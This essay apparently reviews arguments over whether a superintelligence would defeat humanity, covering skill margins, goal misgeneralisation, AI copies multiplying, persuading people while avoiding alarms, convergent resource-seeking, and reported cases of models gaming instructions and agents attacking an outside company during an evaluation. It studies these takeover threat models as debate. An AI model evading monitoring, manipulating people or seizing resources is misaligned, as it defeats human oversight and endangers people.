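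An agent can often get what it wants without predicting far ahead. The friend driving to the airport doesn't know where the traffic will be in half an hour, but can change route when it appears. A pinball player can act each time the ball reaches the flippers. Agents can also avoid chaotic situations. A reader of Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* remarked that only a fool gets into a situation where he needs to perform like a genius to get results he could have had by avoiding it. Heninger himself notes that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out.

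A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* went too far in suggesting that chaotic systems are easy to steer because a tiny push can have a huge effect. Another commenter answered that steering this way requires knowing the system's exact state, and anyone who knew that could already have predicted the system.

Much of what gives an agent power isn't chaotic on the relevant scale. Nobody can predict which companies will dominate in thirty years, but economies and technologies have grown for centuries, and an agent that keeps gaining money, computers and knowledge will usually be better placed for whatever happens. AI Impacts sensibly concludes that Barak and Edelman's argument suggests the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

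Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect limits on AI's skill. They predict that AI will not be much better at forecasting events such as elections than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software. They argue for limiting how much power people give to AI systems rather than trying to guess how intelligent those systems will become. But an AI that was no better than people at predicting elections could still be much better at breaking into computers.

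### Whether the helpers are on our side

People can rely on AI helpers only if the helpers don't have long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman think training is likely to produce helpers without such goals. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next word of human writing. When it generates a long text, it could make a few bad predictions at the start and then fill the page with "blah", which would make the later words very easy to predict. It doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately and never rewarded accepting a loss now for a gain later.

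The example shows that training on short tasks need not produce long-term goals, but it doesn't rule out that such training sometimes will. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right. A system with long-term goals might also do well on short tasks because it expected to gain from doing so. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that short-term training could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this is easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

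People may also contribute less and less to such a partnership. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone at chess, but that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since engines improved sharply, presumably because the people no longer helped. A chess player loses nothing by copying the engine's moves, since the engine's goal is to win the game for them, but a government that did whatever its AI advised would have kept control only in name.

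Since 2022, researchers have tested AI agents on long tasks, with mixed results. The best models made large profits in Vending-Bench, so they can handle a year-long horizon in that kind of simulation. Most models went broke in CEO-Bench, which is much closer to the thought experiment about the two companies. Barak and Edelman would expect that result, but it may only show that those models were still poor managers.

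Barak and Edelman also expected training to become harder as tasks get longer. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6 per cent of attempts will get through a hundred steps (0.95^100), so an agent rewarded only at the end would rarely learn anything. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This is now out of date, because developers have used reinforcement learning widely to train language models in reasoning and programming. But a program can quickly check the results of many of these training tasks, which fits their view that AI's main strength would be in short-term work.

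### Humanity's extra material

People would start with control of the factories, armies and power stations, including the stations that supply the AI's computers. In odds chess, a large enough advantage in material beats any amount of skill, though early forecasts badly underestimated how well improved methods could make up for a missing queen. Even a superintelligence might therefore start too far behind to win.

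In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity's advantage in numbers and resources might not last, and that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in both. AIs can multiply much faster than people. If 10,000 copies doubled every six months, they would number about 10 million after five years. A chess player who starts without a queen isn't given one later, but companies would have commercial reasons to build more computers and run more copies. The copies would need people for chips and electricity for some of that time, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether anyone noticed a problem while the copies were still easy to turn off.

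Humanity also doesn't act as one player. Governments and companies compete, and some might help the AI for their own advantage. In the book's story, institutions hand over computing power because they want cures. In Rutt, *EP 327 Nate Soares on Why Superhuman*, the podcast host recalls that as a phone hacker in the 1970s, he found it remarkably easy to talk people into things they weren't supposed to do. Barak and Edelman are more sceptical about manipulation, and point out how little an adult's intelligence helps them take a toy from a child.

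An AI wouldn't have to persuade any particular person, but each failed attempt could expose it. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and two in a thousand lead someone to raise the alarm. The chance of a success before the first alarm grows with the number of attempts, but it can never exceed one in three, because an alarm is twice as likely as a success. That limit would be higher if the AI were more persuasive or better at choosing people who wouldn't report it, and lower if monitoring were better.

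Chapter 6 of the book is titled "We'd Lose". On the accompanying page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their discussion by calling an attempt to counter or contain a superintelligence "a dicey affair". This milder claim is much easier to defend against the objection about resources, because it requires only that people might fail.

### A loss without a known goal

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so knowing the agent's goal is the hardest condition to meet here, though it seemed the simplest in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares make their forecast without naming a goal, relying on what Bostrom called convergent instrumental reasons: almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and people are using some of these and might interfere.

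Barnett agrees that agents with very different goals would seek control over resources, as a person does by taking an honest job to buy food. But he denies that violent or predatory ways of getting resources would suit almost every goal. An AI that wanted to prove one difficult theorem, for example, might need only a few data centres, which it could rent. The reply to the objection about unknown goals therefore still depends on whether the AI would do better by trading or by seizing, which depends on how much it wants and what it would lose in a conflict.

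The reply also depends on an assumption about which goals are likely. One could argue that very few of the goals an AI might have include human welfare. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges objects to this kind of reasoning with the example of a phone's autocorrect. Nearly all the corrections it could make are wrong, but it does far better than chance because it doesn't choose among them at random. Training doesn't choose goals at random either, so we can infer little about an AI's probable goals from the proportion of possible goals that would be fatal.

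Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them many other desires. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts this as a useful intuition but not as a decisive argument, because evolution and reinforcement learning differ in ways that the book mostly doesn't address. In a small experiment, the CoinRun agent learned a goal that was wrong but close to the right one, and slightly more varied training largely corrected it. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing even a partly correct objective eventually drives everything it leaves out to its minimum.

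If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI's goal would leave people reasonably safe, they can't put more than 70 per cent on disaster from the AI's pursuit of its goal, however capable the AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares can be close to certain of disaster only if nearly every goal that training might produce would be fatal at a high enough level of capability.

### How much better is "superintelligent"?

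Some of the disagreement about the margin comes from the word "superintelligence". Barnett points out that people use it both for something like a "GPT-8" and for an AI with a computer the size of Jupiter. Barak and Edelman's team of people with AI tools might well be able to compete with the GPT-8 but have no chance against the AI with the Jupiter-sized computer. A forecast about "a superintelligence" may sound equally safe in both cases, just as "a stronger player will win" covers both Carlsen playing Caruana and Stockfish playing an amateur.

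The margin required also depends on the prediction. An AI could end up richer than everyone else by being somewhat better at business. To take control by force, it would have to beat governments and perhaps other AIs. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach people in remote places or make the planet uninhabitable. Critics who accept that an AI could become richer than everyone else, but reject the forecast that it would kill everyone, may agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how capable AI will become.

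### A forecast without a track record

Chess ratings summarise thousands of past games, but no one has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Barnett complains that MIRI's researchers seldom make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster. He wrote that several of them seemed to put the probability of disaster this century above 80 per cent without a global pause, while he put it below 20. Moving from 20 to 80 per cent means raising the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which requires evidence at least 16 times as likely if the researchers' theory is right as if it is wrong.

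Yudkowsky answers that end points are easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett thinks this reverses the usual pattern in forecasting, but the pattern has clear exceptions. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but only about one chance in 10^18 of lasting an hour. Physicists know these odds because they have measured half-lives, though, and Barnett replied to examples like this by asking for similar evidence that the arrival of very capable AI leads to one particular end state.

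The best reply in the thread takes a position between the two. It's fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for some earlier predictions, though not for whichever ones a critic chooses, because a theory that predicts an outcome usually implies something about what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can't predict its colour, but can say where telescopes should see it next month. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had predictions for the second month.

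Some recent results fit their view. Language models that received more reinforcement learning gamed their instructions more often, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation. But someone who expects developers to find and fix such faults as they appear would not be very surprised either, so the results support their view much less strongly than the 16-to-1 evidence would. Other developments count against Yudkowsky's judgment. A commenter recalled that he had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and had dismissed the neural networks on which current AI depends. He would now say that predicting how someone will build a superintelligence is a hard call, but he was confident about it then.

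Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence for its title. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly describes the book's case as a chain of thought experiments, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats its main premises as still open. Kokotajlo objected to the word "unfalsifiable" when Barnett used it in 2024. He argued that if the pessimists and their critics expect the same events until it is too late, neither side can test its theory in time, which is unfortunate for everyone but doesn't make the pessimists wrong. If he is right, each side's confidence comes almost entirely from the comparison it started with. Barnett starts from the record of earlier technologies, which mostly benefited people, and Yudkowsky and Soares start from contests between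 unequal minds. Neither includes a case of people building something more capable than themselves at nearly everything.

Neither side can build a track record on the main question. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) notes that questions about the distant future allow very few such rounds. But the two sides seem to disagree about some smaller contests. For example, researchers could have an AI agent working alone and a human manager with AI advisers each run the same company, and compare the results after a month, six months and two years. Barak and Edelman should expect any lead the agent has to shrink over longer periods, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect a sufficiently capable agent's lead to grow.
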